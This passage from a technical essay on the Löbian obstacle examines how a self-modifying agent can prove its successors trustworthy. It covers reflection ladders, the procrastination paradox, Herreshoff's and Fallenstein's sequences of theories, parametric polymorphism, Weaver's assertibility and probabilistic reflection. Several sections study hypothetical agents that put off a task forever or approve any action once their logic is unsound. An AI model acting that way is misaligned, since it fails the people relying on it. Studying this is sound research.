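Alternatively, the parent can read the successor's code and prove that it writes a pair x and y only after accepting a proof in T that x + y = 8 and x × y = 12. The parent must then show that the successor never writes a wrong pair, such as 3 and 5, which have the right sum but the wrong product. T proves that 3 × 5 is not 12, so the instance of the soundness schema "if T proves that 3 × 5 = 12, then 3 × 5 = 12" is equivalent in T to the claim that T does not prove 3 × 5 = 12. But a consistent T cannot prove that any given statement is unprovable in T. The parent therefore cannot rule out that the successor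 will find a proof that 3 × 5 = 12, write 3 and 5, and lose 1,000 dollars.

Only a contradiction in T could produce such a proof, and most people would take that risk. With 20 dollars to gain and 1,000 to lose, the bet is favourable as long as the chance of a false proof is below about 2%. But the parent cannot make this calculation, because in this model it assigns probabilities only to events in its environment, not to mathematical statements. It needs a proof that the successor is at least as good as the default.

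In this case, the successor can avoid the problem by adding and multiplying the numbers itself before writing them, and T can prove that a program with this precaution never writes a wrong pair. The successor cannot take this precaution with a claim that no calculation settles, such as the claim that a certain machine will never overheat. For claims like this, a proof may be the successor's only grounds for acting.

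### Proofs that the parent can replay

A faithful checker seems to avoid the difficulty, because each of its proofs can be translated back into a proof in the old system, T. Suppose the successor has a faster checker and shows the parent a proof that some action is good. The parent can write out the corresponding longer proof in T and run its own checker on it to obtain a theorem of T that the action is good. This does not use the soundness schema, because the translated proof establishes the statement itself, not just that the statement is provable. The *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* sums up Löb's theorem by saying that a system cannot trust its own proofs "until it witnesses them".

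If the parent stays in place and checks every proof, it can safely let the successor propose anything. The old checker still controls every action, so the parent doesn't need to trust the successor. The obstacle arises when the successor is to act alone, because the parent must then establish that the successor's future proofs will all be sound before either of them has found any.

A reader commenting on the walkthrough suggests that the parent verify only that its successor takes no action without a proof in T that the action is safe, and that the successor imposes the same restriction on its own successors. Designers who believe that T is sound have every reason to accept this rule, but it has two drawbacks. The first, which the reader also raises, is that the line of successors can never adopt a stronger logic. The second is that the rule does not follow from the agent's goals, since the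 agent still cannot prove that a successor with this restriction will serve them. The designers have to write the rule in as a special permission, and the agent will apply it even if T is unsound.

Agents with the same proof system can sometimes approve one another without line 4. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* considers an endless sequence of agents that all use PA. Each agent can quit, explode, or continue, and continuing passes the decision to the next agent. Continuing is best as long as no later agent explodes. Each agent searches in a fixed order for proofs about its options and acts on the first suitable proof it finds.

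The outcome depends on which option each agent examines first. Suppose the next agent begins by looking for a proof in favour of exploding. Such a proof would exist if PA were inconsistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. The current agent therefore cannot show that continuing is safe, so it quits, although the next agent would not in fact explode. Suppose instead that every agent begins by looking for a proof in favour of continuing. PA can then prove that if there is a proof that all the agents continue, they all do, because each of them will find a proof in favour of continuing. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that they all continue. Critch's cooperating programs work in a similar way, because the existence of a proof brings about the thing proved. The post describes this success as fragile. The designers of a real system could hardly arrange for the right option to come first every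 time.

### A ladder of weaker systems

Line 4 causes no trouble if the successor's system is weaker than the parent's. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore considered a sequence of systems, each containing the soundness schema for the one before. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let T₁ be T₀ plus uniform reflection for T₀. Uniform reflection, which Feferman used, is the principle that for every property F and every number n, if T₀ proves F(n), then F(n). T₂ adds the same principle for T₁, and so on. Fallenstein and Soares note that all of these systems are consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, one of the very large infinite sizes mentioned in connection with Lean.

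An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because line 4 for T₆ follows from the axioms of T₇. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀, which has no axiom of this kind, so the derivation stops at line 4. That agent could still approve a successor with a far weaker system, such as PA, if the successor's decisions concerned only arithmetic.

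Each rewrite uses up a level, even if it only speeds up one routine. The *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* compares the agent's supply of levels to a telomere, the protective end of a chromosome, which shortens as a cell divides.

Designers could start the agent at a much higher number. If it began with system number 1,000,000 and rewrote itself once an hour, it would not run out of systems for 114 years. Designers could even start at number 10¹⁰⁰, since a checker needs only the number to recognise the axioms. Running out of systems is therefore not a serious practical difficulty in itself, but a very long sequence of systems has another problem, which the procrastination paradox shows.

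The line of agents can also start at an infinite ordinal. Let T_ω be the system that combines all the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. It proves the soundness schema for each of them, so an agent that uses T_ω can approve a successor with any of these systems and can choose which one when it rewrites itself. But the chosen system has a finite number. If that number is a billion, the line has at most a billion rewrites left. Starting at ω × 2 allows two such choices. The first successor might use the system at ω + 1,000, and a thousand rewrites later the line reaches ω and can choose again. Larger ordinals allow more choices, but as in Gentzen's consistency proof, every decreasing sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps. An infinite starting point only removes the need to fix the number of rewrites in advance.

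### What the successors lose

Every step down the ladder also costs some theorems. T₇ proves that T₆ is consistent, and T₆ does not.

The walkthrough uses the hydra game to illustrate how much mathematics can depend on one step. A hydra is a branching tree, and the player cuts off one head, or branch tip, at a time. Unless the head grew straight from the root, the hydra grows new copies of the part of the tree near the cut, and the number of copies increases as the game goes on. The player still eventually wins every game, whatever strategy he follows. For any given height, PA proves that every hydra of that height dies, but it does not prove that all hydras die, so it cannot rule out that its proofs fail beyond some height. PA with one additional level, which the walkthrough calls PA+1, proves the general statement.

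PA+1 needs the uniform reflection principle to get from "for every height h, PA proves that hydras of height h die" to "for every height h, hydras of height h die". Con(PA) alone would not be enough, although the walkthrough says PA+1 succeeds because it "knows" that PA is consistent.

The walkthrough concludes that building ever weaker successors means a real loss of ability. How much this matters depends on the weakest system in the sequence. If that system is PA, the last agent cannot prove some natural theorems about finite trees and whole numbers, including Goodstein's theorem. If it is ZFC, every agent can still prove all of ordinary mathematics, and most of the theorems an agent loses are about the systems above its own. It would need those theorems mainly to approve a successor whose system is as strong as its own.

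### An axiom of self-trust

The parent lacks only line 4, so the designers might add it as an axiom. They want a system T that consists of ZFC and uniform reflection for T itself. The diagonal lemma allows this self-reference in the definition of T. The new axioms look harmless, since they express only what the designers already believe about a system they have chosen to rely on.

T is inconsistent, however. It proves "if □φ, then φ" for every φ, so by Löb's theorem it proves φ, whatever φ is.

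In the example with the registers, the successor would now find a proof that 3 × 5 = 12. It would also find a proof that any action is at least as good as the default. Its checker would accept that proof, so the agent, which previously could approve nothing, would now approve any action.

### The procrastination paradox

Someone might suspect that this collapse is a peculiarity of formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares therefore tell a story that hardly depends on them. An agent wants someone to press a certain button and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. If it waits, its code stays the same, and at the next step it finds itself in exactly the same situation. It reasons as follows:

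1. Suppose the agent waits. At the next step, its later self either presses the button or waits again.
2. The later self waits only if it has an argument that someone will press the button even so.
3. The later self reasons as reliably as the agent does, so this argument is correct.
4. In either case someone will press the button, and the agent can safely wait now.

The agent waits. At the next step it faces the same situation, reasons the same way and waits again, so nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

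The story fits the suggester-verifier design. Pressing has a utility of 1 and is the default. Waiting has the same utility as whatever the agent does next. Let W be the statement that waiting is at least as good as pressing. From the agent's code, T proves that the next version either presses, in which case W holds, or has accepted a proof of W. If T also has the axiom "if T proves W, then W", then T proves W. The checker accepts this proof, so the agent waits.

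Steps 1 and 2 of the informal argument are correct. Step 3 is the soundness schema in everyday language, and it sounds like ordinary confidence in one's own competence. The paradox requires only that a system trust its later versions' reasoning enough, so it can also arise in systems that avoid an outright contradiction. Fallenstein and Soares report that versions of the argument have exposed flaws in two attempts to get around the Löbian obstacle.

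Now suppose the agent and its successor both use plain ZFC. Line 4 is no longer available, so the agent cannot prove that waiting is as good as pressing the button, and it presses the button by default. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox". The limitation that makes an agent reject a harmless copy of itself also prevents it from putting off a task and relying on that copy to do it. Any way around the obstacle has to let the agent trust a harmless copy without letting it procrastinate in this way. The two kinds of trust look alike in the formal model, because in both cases the agent approves a successor based on proofs it has not seen.

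This benefit depends on what the agent does by default when it can prove nothing. In the story it presses the button, but a self-improving machine that can prove nothing will never improve if its default is to carry on unchanged.

### Does the paradox matter in a finite world?

A commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post about a probabilistic version of the problem, objects that the agent's reasoning has no base case. Each step passes the task on, but nothing shows that any agent carries it out. If the line of successors has to end, because the universe is finite or because the first agent built in a countdown, one of the agents will eventually press the button.

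The descending ladder is such a countdown. An agent that starts with T₇ can justify waiting, because its successor with T₆ will either press the button or have a proof in a system that T₇ proves sound. The same holds at each level down to T₁. The agent with T₀ has no such argument, so it presses the button, at most seven steps late. Each extra level allows one more rewrite but also one more step of delay. If the designers start with system number 10¹⁰⁰ to avoid running out of rewrites, the agent can justify putting off the task for 10¹⁰⁰ steps, which is effectively forever.

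Another commenter finds the paradox hard to take seriously, since many methods of reasoning fail on infinite problems and real agents are unlikely to face one. Someone replies that a person sees at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it now. A formal model that leaves this out has not captured how people reason, and it gives little assurance about how a machine will. I think this reply is fair but limited, and the long ladder strengthens it because the failure there does not require an infinite future.

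The most practical suggestion in the discussion is to make pressing the button less valuable the longer the agent waits. Suppose the value falls by 1% with every step. Pressing now is worth 1, and waiting is worth at most 0.99. T can prove this, so a consistent T never proves that waiting is at least as good, and the agent presses at once, even with a very long ladder. The post credits Benja Fallenstein with the more general idea that sufficiently late actions should make only a small difference to the total value. This does not help a system that contains the self-trust axiom, because such a system is inconsistent and therefore proves that waiting is better anyway.

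Discounting also changes the agent's goals. One participant asks whether a wonderful civilisation that lasted for some finite time and then died out could be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely. To an agent that discounts the future, it could, if the time were long enough. This is a considerable drawback in a machine meant to prevent distant catastrophes as well as near ones.

Without discounting, an endless line of systems that each prove the next one sound runs into the paradox, even if no system in the line proves itself sound. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that the systems in such a line, if they include PA, hold only in structures with extra "infinite" elements, like the ones that satisfy the unsound system T*. They may be consistent, but each of them proves something false about the ordinary numbers.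 In the story of the button, they can prove that some agent presses it at a time t, although no agent presses it at time 1, 2, 3 or any other ordinary time. In a sound endless line, each system has to prove something weaker about the next, such as its consistency, as in Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*.

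## Can a line of successors trust one another without growing weaker?

Each rewrite uses up a level on the ladder of ever weaker systems. An agent that rewrites itself forever would need an endless line of systems, each of which proves enough about the next. Below, one system "trusts" another if it proves the other's uniform reflection schema, the version of the soundness schema that covers every number at once. The first agent uses the system T₀, its successor uses T₁, and so on, so the numbering now increases with each successor.

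### An endless descent

The simplest plan is to define each Tₙ as PA plus uniform reflection for Tₙ₊₁. Each definition refers to the next, without end, so it isn't obvious that any systems satisfy them all. In *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, Stiennon reports a proof by Will Sawin, with contributions from Benja Fallenstein, that exactly one sequence of systems satisfies a definition of this kind.

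Unfortunately, every system in the sequence is inconsistent. Let X be the statement that all of them are.

1. Suppose PA proves X.
2. Each Tₙ contains PA, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
3. By its definition, Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. So Tₙ is inconsistent, whatever n is, and X holds.

PA can carry out these steps itself, so it proves "if PA proves X, then X". By Löb's theorem, PA proves X, and since PA is sound, X is true.

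The argument assumes very little trust, only that each system proves the next one consistent. But PA must also prove, in a single statement, that this holds for every system in the sequence. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with the general result that no program can list a sequence of consistent extensions of PA for which PA proves that each extension proves the next one consistent.

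### Herreshoff's condition

Marcello Herreshoff found a way to keep the trust while preventing PA from proving the general claim. Let ψ(n) be the statement that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF. Tₙ now consists of PA and, for every property F, the axiom:

if ψ(n), then for every number k, if Tₙ₊₁ proves F(k), then F(k).

If ZF is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n, and PA can prove each case by running a proof checker on n. Each Tₙ therefore trusts Tₙ₊₁, just as in the simple definition. But PA cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for all n, because that statement is Con(ZF), so step 3 above no longer works in PA for every system in the line.

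The proof that these systems are consistent starts inside ZF:

1. Suppose ZF is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a proof of a contradiction in it.
2. Then ψ(n) is false, so the extra axioms of Tₙ have no effect, and Tₙ proves the same theorems as PA.
3. Tₙ₋₁ is then PA plus uniform reflection for PA, Tₙ₋₂ has one more level, and T₀ is an ordinary ladder with n levels. ZF proves that all such finite ladders are consistent, so T₀ is consistent.

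ZF thus proves that if ZF is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. Equivalently, it proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZF is consistent. Suppose T₀ were inconsistent. ZF could prove this by checking the derivation of the contradiction, so ZF would prove its own consistency and, by the second theorem, be inconsistent. Hence T₀ is consistent if ZF is. T₁ is then consistent too, because T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent, and if T₁ were inconsistent, T₀ would also prove that and so be inconsistent. The same argument applies to each later system in the line.

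The systems are nevertheless unsound, as the button example shows. Suppose agent n waits if Tₙ proves that some later agent will press the button, and presses it otherwise. No program could follow this rule exactly, since it might have to search forever for a proof, but the diagonal lemma lets us define the rule in arithmetic.

T₀ proves that agent 1 or a later agent presses the button, because either agent 1 presses it or T₁ proves that a later agent does, and T₀ trusts T₁. The same reasoning works in every Tₙ. Every agent therefore has the proof it needs to wait, and none ever presses the button.

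PA can formalize this whole argument on the assumption that ZF is consistent, because that assumption lets it prove that every system in the line trusts the next. So PA proves that if ZF is consistent, nobody presses the button. T₀ contains PA, so it proves this too, but it also proves that somebody does press the button. T₀ therefore proves that ZF is inconsistent, which nearly all mathematicians believe is false.

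An agent with this system could approve any number of rewrites, but it would also expect a search for contradictions in ZF to succeed. The same kind of error made the unsound system T* dangerous.

The idea behind the condition dates back at least to 1988, though the people at MIRI may not have known this. Łełyk and Walsh describe a sequence that Albert Visser published that year, in which each system has uniform reflection for the next one as long as no number up to n codes a contradiction in ZF. They note that most known endless sequences of this kind depend on self-reference or some other ad hoc trick, and that it may be impossible to build one from natural systems.

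### A line of sound systems

Fallenstein and Paul Christiano kept Herreshoff's condition but asked for less trust. In Fallenstein's note, Tₙ is PA plus a single axiom:

if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

Here ψ(n) refers to ZFC instead of ZF, which doesn't affect the argument. The proof of consistency is almost the same as before, but soundness now follows immediately because the only axiom Tₙ adds to PA is the true statement that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent if a certain condition holds.

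Consistency alone supports a useful kind of trust. Let F be a property that a program can check, and suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves that every number has F. If some number lacked F, a calculation would show this, and Tₙ₊₁ would also prove that the number lacked F, which would make Tₙ₊₁ inconsistent. Since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, Tₙ can conclude that every number has F. Tₙ can therefore trust its successor about every statement of this form. Fallenstein's example is the goal "do not destroy the world", which has this form if a program could calculate, for each time t, whether the world still exists at t.

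The successors do grow slightly weaker, since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove this itself, but the loss is limited. Logicians often measure a system's strength by an ordinal, which for PA is ε₀, the ordinal in Gentzen's consistency proof. Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ does, so this ordinal never rises along the line. It can fall only finitely many times, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals ends. From some agent onwards, all the systems therefore have the same ordinal. Fallenstein conjectures that every system in the line has the same ordinal as PA.

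The line can also avoid depending on ZFC if ψ(n) states that n does not code a contradiction in T₀ itself. Anyone who accepts PA, PA + Con(PA) and all the later finite stages as consistent then has reason to accept every system in the line.

Most goals are not of the form "this never happens", and the target theorem of a suggester-verifier agent compares expected utilities. Fallenstein and Soares show how to put such a comparison into the right form by discounting. Suppose a program can calculate the expected utility of each future step, and the steps have weights that add up to a finite total. If step t has the weight 1/2ᵗ, for instance, everything after the tenth step has a combined weight of only 1/1,024. Now compare two totals:

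- the proposed action gets its calculated utility up to some time s, and the maximum possible utility after that
- the default action gets its calculated utility up to some time t, and none after that

The proposed action is at least as good as the default exactly when the first total is at least as large as the second for every choice of s and t. A program can check each case, so the comparison is the kind of statement on which the systems trust one another. An agent in this line can justify an endless series of rewrites. The drawback of discounting is that the agent cares very little about the distant future, as in the story of the button.

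### How much trust an endless line allows

Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay proved that there are endless lines of sound systems in which each system proves the next one consistent. Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh later determined how much more than consistency each system can prove about the next. Łełyk and Walsh state their results in terms of the number of times a statement alternates between "for every" and "there is".

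| Each system trusts the next about statements of the form | Example | Can the systems also be right about such statements? |
|---|---|---|
| for every ... | No accident ever happens | Yes |
| for every ... there is ... | Someone eventually repairs every fault | Yes |
| for every ... there is ... for every ... | Every machine reaches a time after which it never fails | No, if a program can list the systems |

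The impossibility in the last row is another consequence of the second theorem. A system is called 2-consistent if adding any true statement of the second form to it causes no contradiction. This turns out to be equivalent to being right about statements of the third form. Let D be the claim that some program lists an endless line of systems in which T₀ is 2-consistent and each system proves the next one 2-consistent. Start with a modest system of arithmetic that all the systems in the line contain, and add D to it. The result proves its own consistency:

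1. By D, there is such a line. Each system from T₁ onwards proves the next one 2-consistent. This is a true statement of the second form, since it claims that for every n there is a certain proof.
2. T₀ is 2-consistent, so adding this statement to T₀ causes no contradiction.
3. T₀ also proves that T₁ is 2-consistent. With the added statement, it therefore proves D, because the line that starts at T₁ is an example.
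4. So T₀ together with D is consistent, and the same is true of the modest system together with D.

By the second theorem, a system that proves this about itself is inconsistent, so D is false. The argument fails for the second row of the table because T₀ only has to be compatible with true statements of the first form, and the claim in step 1 is more complex than statements of that form.

In a line that fits the second row, the agents also trust one another about the claim that someone will press the button, but they cannot put off pressing it forever. If every agent found a proof that a later one would press it, and waited, nobody would press it and the proofs would have a false conclusion. This cannot happen, because the systems prove only true claims of this kind. So if each agent searches only for a limited time, one of them eventually fails to find a proof and presses the button. Each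 system does prove the next one trustworthy, but at some point the proof is too long for the agent's search.

Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov asked whether an endless line could fit the last row if no program can list it. Łełyk and Walsh show the answer depends on the complexity of the line's definition and on its encoding in arithmetic, and some encodings allow such lines. These lines are of little use to a self-improving machine, though, because if each agent is a program that writes the next, a program can list the whole line by running the agents in turn. The limit is stricter for statements that begin "for every set of numbers". *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis* (2021) proves that suitably defined systems cannot form an endless line, whether or not a program can list it.

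### One system for every agent

Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present in their 2013 paper, avoids the descent by giving all the agents the same system. It extends the language of PA with a new symbol κ, which stands for some whole number that the axioms do not specify. The system, T_κ, has an axiom for every statement φ(κ):

if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

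The axiom resembles the self-trust axiom that made an agent's system inconsistent, but it lowers κ by 1 in the conclusion. This small change makes it possible to prove T_κ sound by induction on the value of κ:

1. If κ is 0, the new axioms have no effect, and the axioms of PA are true. So every theorem of T_κ is true when κ is 0.
2. Suppose every theorem is true when κ is n, and now let κ be n + 1. The new axiom states that if T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(n). This is true by assumption, so every theorem is also true when κ is n + 1.

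All the theorems of T_κ are therefore true whatever number κ is. To see why this doesn't conflict with the second theorem, let φ be "0 = 1", which does not mention κ. The axiom then states that if κ is greater than 0, T_κ is consistent. T_κ cannot prove that κ is greater than 0, because its theorems are also true when κ is 0.

The agents' goal has to mention κ as well. Suppose an agent acts only if it has a proof in T_κ that the world will then be safe for the next κ steps. It can approve a successor with the same system and the same rule:

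1. If κ is 0, the goal covers no steps, and there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ is greater than 0, the successor will act only if T_κ proves that its action keeps the world safe for κ steps. By the axiom, the action keeps the world safe for κ − 1 steps.
3. The parent proves separately that the present step is safe. Together with the κ − 1 steps that follow, this makes κ steps.

The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, and no agent in the line proves fewer theorems than the one before it. The designers, who know that T_κ is sound for every value of κ, can conclude that the world will be safe for a million steps, or for any other number. The agent cannot conclude this, because it cannot rule out that κ is 0 and its system is inconsistent. It still approves the successor because its goal covers only the first κ steps.

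This restricts the goals to those that the designers can divide into steps. "Someone presses the button eventually" is not one of them, because no finite number of steps without a press would violate it. To justify waiting, an agent would have to show that its successor's proof about the button is correct even if κ is 0. The axiom does not help in that case, so the agent presses the button by default.

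In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a related method in the theorem prover HOL4. For a given statement φ, their tool constructs a HOL4 proof of "if φ is provable, then φ". Like Harrison's consistency proof for HOL Light, the proof needs an extra assumption, here that a certain very large infinite size exists. This assumption provides a collection of sets in which all of HOL's axioms hold, so anything provable in HOL is true of that collection. The tool mainly has to show that φ means the same thing there as it does outside. Each further level of trust requires another such size, so Fallenstein and Kumar assume an infinite hierarchy of them and leave the level unspecified, much as T_κ leaves κ unspecified. They designed the method for verifying programs that replace themselves, but the tool only helps with the reasoning and does not rewrite programs.

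### Weaver's four problems

An agent should be able to use proofs about proofs for more than approving a successor. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) considers a machine M that may take a certain action once it has proved a statement A in its system. He describes four situations in which M seems to have every reason to act but cannot.

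| Problem | What M has established |
|---|---|
| Naturalistic trust | An assistant that uses the same system has proved A |
| Reflective trust | A has a proof, which M knows how to write out, but the proof is astronomically long |
| Reflectively coherent trust | A has the form "for every n, F(n)", and for every n, M's system proves F(n) |
| Disjunctive trust | Either A is true or A is provable |

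In the first case, M can still replay the assistant's proof, but in the second, even replaying it is impractical. The designers could solve both problems by letting M act on a proof that A is provable as well as on a proof of A.

This change does not help with the other two problems. In the fourth, M has proved that one of two things holds, either of which would justify the action, but it may be unable to prove which. Weaver shows that it would be disastrous to let M delete every reference to provability from what it has proved and act on the rest. PA proves the second theorem for itself, in the form "if PA proves that PA is consistent, then PA proves that 0 = 1". Without the references to PA's proofs, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

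Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked for a system that solves the third problem by itself. Whenever it proves that each case F(n) is provable, it should also prove that F(n) holds for every n. They claimed to meet this demand, but Weaver proves that no consistent system with a proof checker can do so if it includes PA. As explained earlier, any such system already proves that each number provably does not code a contradiction. If it met the demand, it would also prove its own consistency.

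Taken literally, the claim is false, but their constructions have weaker forms of the property. In Herreshoff's line, Tₙ can infer that all cases hold from the fact that Tₙ₊₁ proves each of them, but it cannot infer this from its own proofs. T_κ can make this inference from its own proofs, but only if κ is greater than 0 and with κ − 1 in place of κ. In Weaver's example, this gives the harmless result that T_κ is consistent if κ is greater than 0. These weaker forms are enough for approving successors, the constructions' main purpose.

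### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver's own solution adds a new predicate, "assertible". The system still cannot prove itself sound, but it can prove something similar about assertibility. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. Unlike "provable", the word does not refer to proofs in any particular formal system.

Weaver's axioms include the principles that "for every n, F(n)" is assertible exactly when F(n) is assertible for each n, and that if "A implies B" and A are both assertible, so is B. They also include capture, the principle that if A, then A is assertible. He leaves out the converse, release, which is the principle that if A is assertible, then A. Accepting release would mean affirming all justifications at once, including those that rely on release, and Weaver regards this as circular. For a similar reason, he does not assume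 that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

These restrictions make the liar paradox harmless. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L holds, then by capture L is assertible, which contradicts L. So L is false. With release, L would be true if it were assertible, so we could infer from its falsity that it is not assertible. But that is what L states, so L would be true after all. Without release, the argument stops at the conclusion that L is false.

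A system S that includes PA can be extended to a system S⁺ by adding the new predicate, its axioms, and one more axiom stating that all the others are assertible. Weaver proves that S⁺ proves the single statement "every theorem of S⁺ is assertible". S⁺ can do this by induction on the lines of a proof, because the axioms are assertible and the rule of inference preserves assertibility. S⁺ also proves that its own consistency is assertible. It proves that, for each number, it can prove that the number does not code a proof of a contradiction. Each of these cases is therefore assertible, and the axiom for "for every" makes the general statement assertible too. The second theorem does not apply, because without release S⁺ cannot infer from this that it is consistent.

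M now gets one extra permission, which Weaver calls the box rule. If a proof of A would allow an action, a proof that A is assertible allows it too. This solves all four problems. Provable statements are assertible, so M can act on its assistant's report or on the existence of a very long proof. If every case F(n) is provable, then every case is assertible, and so is the general statement. If A is either true or provable, then it is assertible in both cases, and the first case follows from capture.

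The box rule is safe if S is sound. Weaver proves that S⁺ then never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible, or that it is assertible that the statement is assertible, and so on for any number of repetitions. Consistency alone isn't enough. If S is PA with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, S⁺ proves that "0 = 1" is provable and therefore assertible. Every other statement then becomes assertible, and M may do anything.

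M cannot rule this out with its own proof system. Weaver notes that if S is consistent, his axioms can all hold when "assertible" applies to every sentence, so S⁺ never proves that "0 = 1" is not assertible. Its theorem about its own soundness is therefore compatible with every sentence being assertible, and gives M no protection. M depends instead on its designers, who have to believe that S is sound before they install the box rule.

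Approving a successor that acts on its own is harder than accepting an assistant's report. Weaver first suggests letting successors prove theorems but not act, which makes them assistants. For successors that do act, he adds an infinite sequence of numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each 1 greater than the next. Agent 1 may act if it can prove that its action makes it assertible that it is assertible, and so on κ₁ times, that the goal is achieved. Agent 2 needs κ₂ repetitions, one fewer.

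Agent 1 knows that agent 2 will act only on a proof that the goal is then assertible κ₂ times over. Everything provable is assertible, so the proof requirement adds one repetition, for a total of κ₂ + 1, which equals κ₁. Agent 1 may therefore activate agent 2 if it can also prove that agent 2 will take some action. All the agents use the same system, and the line can continue indefinitely.

No ordinary numbers satisfy all these equations, because κ₁ would have to be greater than every ordinary number. Any finite number of the equations can be satisfied together, so adding them all to a consistent system does not produce a contradiction. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. He doubts that the problem has any standard solution as currently posed, and he assumes, without proof, that his results about soundness and safety carry over to the enlarged system.

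The button example is a reason to doubt this assumption. Every agent could press the button, so each agent can prove that the next will take some action. The rule therefore always permits an agent to activate the next one, and it doesn't require any of them to press the button.

### Giving up self-knowledge

Weaver blocks Löb's theorem by leaving out the step from "assertible" to "true". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead leaves out one of the three conditions that Löb's proof uses. It does this for logics of knowledge and belief, which philosophers and game theorists use to model rational agents.

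In the standard logic of knowledge, called S5, whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows this truth axiom. The agent also knows every theorem of the logic, and if it knows both φ and "if φ, then ψ", it knows ψ. These last two rules correspond to the conditions C1 and C2 on provability. C3 corresponds to positive introspection, which says that an agent who knows φ also knows that it knows φ. S5 does not list positive introspection as an axiom, but it follows from the axioms.

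If the agent can also form sentences about its own knowledge that refer to themselves, Löb's proof still works with "known" in place of "provable". The agent knows that whatever it knows is true, so by Löb's theorem it knows every statement, including the false ones. The usual logic of belief assumes only that the agent never believes a contradiction, not that its beliefs are true, but it fails too. By the second theorem, applied to belief, an agent that believes its own beliefs are consistent also believes a contradiction.

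The two proposed logics keep the truth axiom and give up positive introspection. One replaces it with Reasonable Belief, a principle under which an agent believes φ only if its beliefs leave open the possibility that it knows φ. The other uses a slightly weaker version of this principle. Under either logic, an agent might know that a rewrite is safe without knowing that it knows this.

A program that acts on formal proofs does not have this choice, because C3 is a theorem about the standard provability predicate of any system with enough arithmetic. So the proposal could apply only to agents whose knowledge works in some other way.

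Even for these agents it does not go far enough, because in 1963 the logician Richard Montague showed that the truth axiom leads to a contradiction even without positive introspection. Let D be the sentence "the agent does not know D".

1. Suppose the agent knows D. Then D is true, so the agent does not know D. This is a contradiction, so the agent does not know D.
2. That is what D states, so D is true.
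3. Steps 1 and 2 prove D within the logic, and the agent knows every theorem of the logic, so the agent knows D. This contradicts step 1.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* states that human-like agents can form self-referential sentences, but it proves the two logics sound only for a language without such sentences. Adding the self-referential sentence D to the language makes both logics inconsistent. An agent that can form such sentences has to give up either the truth axiom or the rule that it knows every theorem.

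## Does replacing certainty with probability remove the obstacle?

An agent might need only high confidence, not certainty, that its successor is right. In the register example, a risk of up to about 2% was acceptable, but the suggester-verifier agent could not weigh that risk because it assigns probabilities only to events in its environment. If it could also assign them to mathematical statements, Löb's theorem would not directly limit its confidence, because the theorem limits what a system can prove. But the agent would have to reason about its own probabilities, and self-reference causes problems there too.

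### A language with its own probability function

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a system that uses probability in place of certainty in 2013. A language that can express enough arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, but MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) reports their finding that it can contain its own "subjective probability" function.

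They start with a theory such as ZFC and add a new symbol, P, to its language. They then look for a function ℙ that gives a probability to every sentence, including sentences that contain P. Every theorem must have probability 1 and every refutable statement probability 0, and ℙ(φ) must always equal the probability of "φ and ψ" plus the probability of "φ and not ψ". The symbol P is supposed to stand for ℙ. Their reflection principle makes it do so almost exactly. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

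if a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

For example, if the system gives φ a probability of 0.7, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and within every narrower interval around 0.7. It does not have to be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

This small gap prevents a version of the liar paradox. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that is true exactly when the system assigns G a probability below 30% (G ↔ P(G) < 0.3).

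1. Suppose ℙ(G) is less than 0.3. By the reflection principle, the system is certain that P(G) < 0.3. That is what G states, so ℙ(G) is 1, which contradicts the supposition.
2. Suppose ℙ(G) is greater than 0.3. Then the system is certain that P(G) > 0.3, so it is certain that G is false, and ℙ(G) is 0. This is also a contradiction.
3. So ℙ(G) is exactly 0.3.

G is therefore false, since 0.3 is not less than 0.3. If the system gave probability 1 to the value being exactly 0.3, it would give G a probability of 0, and the paradox would return. Instead, it gives a 30% probability to the value being very slightly below 0.3 and 70% to its being 0.3 or very slightly above. Any gap between the value and 0.3 must be smaller than 1/n for every ordinary positive whole number n, so a gap can exist only in structures with extra "infinite" elements, like those that satisfy the unsound system T*.

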